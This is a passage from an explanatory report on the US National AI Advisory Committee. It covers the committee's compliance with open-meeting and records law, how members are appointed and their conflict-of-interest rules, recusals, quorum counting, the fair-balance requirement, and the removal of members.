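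The charter's wording therefore prevents the subcommittee's specialists from sending the President a recommendation that the full committee has edited, delayed or dropped. But any advice that does reach the President has the backing of the full committee, and the public has a right to watch the final debate even if the subcommittee meets in private.

### CAIDP's complaint

On 28 October 2022 CAIDP wrote to the committee, saying that the committee was failing to comply with FACA. CAIDP objected to the drafting contract and asked the committee to post all documents that members had received or prepared, give the public a meaningful role, and establish the law enforcement subcommittee. CAIDP had already noted that, as of 13 October, neither the meeting records nor the public's comments appeared to be online.

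NIST corrected one of these problems within days. NIST's *Comments Received for Public NAIAC Meeting* (2022), created on 1 November, lists four comments for the October meeting, two of them from people at CAIDP. The timing suggests that the letter prompted the posting. CAIDP added that comments were still missing for an "April meeting", apparently meaning the committee's first meeting, in May 2022.

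The subcommittee took longer. CAIDP found that its members' names appeared on the committee's website at some point in 2023, but there was still no information about its work as of 3 August 2023. The subcommittee published its first-year report in February 2024, more than three years after Congress had required its creation.

CAIDP also continued to accuse the committee of breaking the law. In its entry for the February 2023 meeting, it alleged that the committee had violated FACA and FOIA by releasing only an agenda, with nothing about its activities or proposed recommendations. The lack of online records does not prove this. NIST would have broken FACA's rule on records if it had refused to let someone inspect them, and CAIDP does not describe such a refusal. CAIDP had a stronger case about the subcommittee, which Congress had plainly required.

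On the day of its letter, CAIDP also sent the Commerce Department a FOIA request for the minutes, working papers, drafts and other documents that FACA opens to the public. Commerce agreed to expedite the request and to treat CAIDP as a news organization, which usually reduces fees. The committee had not answered CAIDP's complaint about FACA by 16 November, and CAIDP reports no outcome for the records request.

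### The lawsuit over an earlier AI commission

A similar dispute had already gone to court. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study AI and national defense. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued the commission in 2019 for access to its records and meetings.

Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington ruled for EPIC in December 2019, holding that the commission was an agency under FOIA and had to answer requests for records. In June 2020 he ruled for EPIC again, holding that the commission was also an advisory committee under FACA and rejecting the government's argument that a body could not be both.

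The AI committee's position under FACA is simpler because section 5104 expressly places it under that Act. The FOIA ruling probably does not apply to the committee. McFadden relied on the commission's founding law, which classed the commission as an "independent establishment" of the government, and section 5104 has no such wording. People who want the committee's records under FOIA therefore have to ask Commerce or NIST, as CAIDP did.

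The rulings may matter more for the law enforcement subcommittee. McFadden gave great weight to Congress's wording, and a judge who read section 5104 the same way might decide that the subcommittee advises the President directly. Anyone bringing such a case would have to rely on the statutes, because GSA states that its rule creates no rights enforceable in court.

### What is online now

Before the October 2024 meeting, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) Hybrid Meeting* (2024) directed the public to the committee's page on ai.gov, a White House website, for recordings and minutes of past meetings. A copy of that page from January 2025, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), also links to the committee's charter and recommendations.

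NIST's list of reports, recommendations, findings and statements now links instead to copies that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, saved on 21 January 2025. Presumably the originals had disappeared from ai.gov, or NIST expected them to. One document, a summary of a discussion about AI and American workers, is available only by emailing NIST.

The list includes no agendas or minutes, and NIST tells people to email if they want them. Some agendas and drafts are still on NIST's website, as are the four public comments from October 2022. Answering requests by email is compatible with FACA if NIST actually sends the records and does not insist on a FOIA request. But GSA advises posting minutes online, and relying on email makes the committee's debates harder to follow than its conclusions.

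## Who may serve, and how are conflicts of interest handled?

The Secretary of Commerce chooses the committee's members and can remove them. Many of the people who know most about AI work for companies that sell it, and Congress wanted some of them on the committee. Federal ethics rules generally let these members advise on AI policy that affects the whole field, including their employers, but not on matters that single out their employers.

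### How the Secretary fills the seats

Anyone can nominate a candidate, including themselves. NIST asks for a résumé, a letter describing the candidate's field, and confirmation that the candidate knows about the nomination. Under the charter, the Secretary must also seek suggestions from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientific bodies, and the defense and law enforcement communities. The Secretary must consider these suggestions but need not follow them or explain the final choice. If the chairperson leaves, the vice chairperson fills in until the Secretary appoints a replacement.

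NIST does not accept registered federal lobbyists "in an individual capacity", a rule it announced in the Federal Register's *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021) and repeated in the Federal Register (2025). As worded, the rule apparently lets a lobbyist serve as the representative of a company or trade group.

NIST's list of the first 27 members shows that 12 worked for companies, 7 for universities and 8 for nonprofit, labor or trade organizations. The company members included James Manyika of Google, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Ashley Llorens of Microsoft, Christina Montgomery of IBM, Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services and Keith Strier of Nvidia. Victoria Espinel led BSA, a trade association for software companies, so industry arguably held 13 of the 27 seats.

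None of the 27 members worked for a federal laboratory or a disability rights organization, although Congress had asked for perspectives from both. Commerce could reply that the request did not reserve seats for either.

Four more members, appointed by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, joined in September 2024: Aneesh Chopra of the health data company Arcadia, Christopher Howard of Arizona State University, Angie Cooper of the nonprofit Heartland Forward, and Beth Cobert, a former president of the Markle Foundation. Some of the original members had left by then, and in January 2025 the committee again had 27 members.

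NIST no longer publishes a list of the committee's members, so it is hard to tell who belongs to it now. According to NAIAC's January 2025 list, the terms of the 23 remaining original members ended in April 2025, and those of the four newer members run to September 2027. If the Secretary has not reappointed or added anyone since, the committee has at most four members, fewer than its charter's minimum of nine. The terms of the law enforcement subcommittee's ten listed members ended in March 2026.

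### Three kinds of member

Commerce appoints each member in one of three capacities, and the DFO tells members individually which one applies to them:

- A special government employee (SGE) is an outsider whom the Secretary appoints for personal expertise. SGEs are supposed to give their own judgment, and federal conflict-of-interest law applies to them.
- A representative member speaks for an outside interest, such as an industry or a labor union. The ethics laws do not treat representatives as government employees, so they do not have to file the disclosure form or recuse themselves under the conflict law.
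- A regular government employee already works for a federal agency, for example at a federal laboratory, and remains subject to the ethics rules for federal staff.

The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules for the executive branch, issued *Federal Advisory Committee Appointments* (2005) to help agencies tell SGEs from representatives. The distinction depends more on the reason for the appointment than on the member's job. An AFL-CIO official should be an SGE if the Secretary wants the official's personal knowledge of labor markets, but a representative if the Secretary wants someone to put the unions' case.

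NIST also supports an advisory committee on semiconductors, and according to NIST its members are all either representatives or regular government employees. A chip company executive can openly argue for the industry there without facing the conflict-of-interest rules for special government employees, which do apply to an executive whom the Secretary appoints to the AI committee for personal expertise.

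The Commerce Department does not appear to have published which AI committee members serve as special government employees (SGEs) and which serve as representatives. At least some were probably SGEs, because two members recused themselves from votes in February 2024 and a representative would have had little reason to do so.

### Disclosure and the conflict law

Under the charter, special government employees (SGEs) must file a financial disclosure report, OGE Form 450, every year and complete ethics training. The form is confidential, so government ethics officials can compare a member's finances with the committee's agenda but the public cannot.

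The main restriction on special government employees (SGEs) is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, it prohibits federal employees, including SGEs, from taking part officially in "particular matters" in which they or their outside employers have a financial interest.

A particular matter focuses on specific people or organizations, or on an identifiable class of them, such as AI developers. Advice on improving AI education for the whole country would usually be too broad to fall under the law. Advice on safety tests for AI developers could well fall under it, in which case a developer's employee could not vote on the advice without an exemption.

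That exemption is in section 2640.203(g) of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014). It allows SGEs on advisory committees to take part in a particular matter "of general applicability" if the conflict comes from an outside job or the prospect of one, as long as the matter has no "special or distinct effect" on the member or employer other than as part of a class. Ethics training from the Department of Veterans Affairs describes it as the most significant exception for these SGEs.

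In the regulation's example, a chemist at a drug company developing an AIDS vaccine may help an advisory committee write standards for AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards would affect every organization developing one. But a university employee may not help a committee judge how well that university carried out a federal research grant.

Suppose a member of the committee works for an AI company but owns none of its stock. The member may vote on whether all developers of advanced AI models should report serious accidents to the government, because the proposal would affect the company only as one developer among many. But if the committee considers whether federal agencies should stop using that company's model after a security failure, the member must stay out of both the debate and the vote.

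A proposal to regulate only the most powerful models would be harder to classify, because it might be worded generally but affect just three or four companies. The regulation uses the same "special or distinct effect" test in an exemption for federal employees on leave from universities. Its example is a grant program open to all universities, where only two or three are likely to win grants. An employee on leave from one of those two or three may not help develop the program. By the same logic, an employee of a leading AI company might have to recuse themselves from advising on rules that only a handful of companies would have to follow.

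The exemption also does not cover stock in the member's employer. In another of the regulation's examples, an engineer who owns $20,000 of stock in a defense contractor advises the Defense Department on future missiles. The engineer may not take part in matters affecting the contractor without a waiver or a separate exemption for stockholdings. This rule could restrict many of the AI committee's members who work for companies, even on general policy, because technology companies often pay senior staff partly in stock. An exemption covers small holdings of publicly traded stock, but not shares in a private company.

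### Waivers

An SGE with a conflict may still be able to take part if the government grants a waiver. The official responsible for the member's appointment, or a delegate, must first review the member's disclosure form. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers*, the official must then certify in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The waiver should describe the financial interest, the matters it covers and any limits on what the member may do.

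The Secretary of Commerce appoints the committee's members. A member with a large stockholding may therefore depend on the Secretary, or the Secretary's delegate, for both the appointment and a waiver to take part in matters the stockholding would otherwise bar. The regulations provide for public access to waivers, but not to disclosure forms. It is not known whether Commerce has ever granted a waiver to a committee member.

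### Recusals in practice

Two members recused themselves on 22 February 2024, when the committee voted on how much federal law enforcement agencies should disclose about their use of AI. NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that Llorens, of Microsoft, recused from a proposal to narrow the reporting exception for "common commercial products". Ayanna Howard of Ohio State University recused from a proposal to narrow the exception for sensitive law enforcement uses. The minutes give no reason for either recusal.

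Manyika of Google, Sivasubramanian of Amazon and Montgomery of IBM voted on the proposal from which Llorens recused himself, though their companies also sell commercial software. This does not show that they broke the rules. If they were SGEs, the exemption would normally let them vote on a reporting rule that covered a whole class of products. Llorens may have recused himself because he owned Microsoft stock, because he expected the proposal to affect Microsoft differently from its competitors, or out of caution.

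Ten weeks later, NIST scheduled a presentation called "Ethics guidance to inform conflict decision" for the meeting of 2 May 2024. On NAIAC's agenda, it came just before the members' debate on drafts about AI safety and government purchases of AI, two subjects in which many of their employers had a stake. The minutes do not appear to be online, so it is unclear whether any members recused themselves.

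### Counting a quorum

Conflicts also change the number of members the committee needs for a vote. The NIST charter sets the quorum at a majority of the members without a conflict, or half if the committee has an even number of members. With no conflicts, the quorum is 14 for a committee of 27 and 13 for a committee of 26. If 5 of 27 members have conflicts, the quorum is 12, a majority of the remaining 22.

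The last figure is debatable. The committee has 27 members, so the exception for even numbers does not seem to apply. But if Commerce meant only the 22 members without conflicts, 11 would be enough.

This ambiguity did not matter in February 2024, when 18 of the committee's 24 members voted on the proposal from which Llorens recused himself. It could matter on a subject that directly affected many members' employers. If all 12 company employees among the first 27 members had recused themselves, the quorum would have been eight, and five votes could have decided the committee's advice to the President.

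### Balance, influence and the courts

FACA requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" and its advice not to be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest" (both quoted in ACUS's *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees*, 1989). This committee's appointing authority is the Secretary of Commerce, so the law is meant to protect members from the official who chose them as well as from outside lobbies. FACA gives no formula for balance and does not define inappropriate influence, and judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce such general language.

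The Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees. District courts in Washington, D.C., and Massachusetts ruled that they had no power to review the policy, but two appeals courts overturned those decisions in 2020, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

In the Washington case, the appeals court held that mandatory language in GSA's regulations gave judges a standard for reviewing the policy, according to Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). The court also ruled that the EPA had not reasonably explained its change of policy. The other appeals ruling, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, was mainly procedural and sent the case back to the lower court.

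Another federal court struck down the EPA's policy on 15 April 2020. The EPA could no longer use it to exclude grant holders, but the court did not require the agency to reopen any committee's membership, according to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*.

These rulings would help someone challenge a general policy at Commerce, such as a ban on members from civil rights groups. They would be less useful for challenging the Secretary's choice of one candidate over another. GSA has rewritten its regulations since 2020, so a court would also have to check whether the new text still gives it a standard to apply.

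In March 2026 a federal judge blocked individual appointments to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises on vaccines. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dismissed all 17 of its members and chosen replacements. The judge found that the new committee was probably not "fairly balanced", according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026).

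The government appealed, arguing in its *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that the order would serve as "a template for judicial credentialing" of advisory committee appointments across the government. A government lawyer told the appeals court on 6 October that the committee could not meet because the judge might block any new appointments too (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). One appeals judge said he could not tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. No decision on the appeal is known.

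If the order survives, a Commerce Secretary who appointed only technology executives to the AI committee would face a serious legal risk. Section 5104 would add to that risk because it lists the kinds of organizations whose perspectives Congress wanted. But a challenger would first have to show that the appointments had caused harm. In *Young v. U.S. EPA* (2022), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted the appeals court's earlier suggestion that people "directly affected" by a committee's work can challenge its membership.

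In the vaccine case, the judge found that the groups that sued had been harmed because Kennedy had removed them from the committee's working groups. A civil rights group might find it harder to show that the AI committee directly affected it, since the committee's advice is not binding. Even a successful lawsuit might leave the committee with too few members to meet.

### Removal and the freedom to disagree

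The balance requirement may limit a Secretary's choice of new members, but it does not give existing members a right to stay. Even a body that Congress created can lose all its members. On 24 April 2026, the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which only Congress can dissolve, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

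A member who wants to keep the seat therefore has a reason not to anger the Secretary. Commerce still allows members to disagree in public without asking permission. The charter requires a disclaimer only if they mention their role on the committee in a personal statement. The disclaimer must say that the views are their own and not those of the committee, NIST, the President or several other parts of the government.

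In 2023, some members published their own views in the "member perspectives" section of the committee's first annual report. Data & Society's *Member Perspective* reproduces a joint statement from the public draft, including the disclaimer. Data & Society is a research institute whose executive director, Janet Haven, was a committee member. The charter does not guarantee members space for separate views, so a later report could leave them out.

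Members have also disagreed during meetings. In February 2024 Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS asked whether disclosing more about police AI might hinder federal law enforcement. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an AI company, asked whether the committee should call for regular audits of agencies' AI inventories. Nobody voted against a proposal in the four votes that day, but 60 of the 68 votes in favor were for approval "with edits". Members seem to have settled most of their differences by changing the text.

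Those members advised the administration that had appointed them, which probably made disagreement less risky. They are known to have met only once under President Trump.
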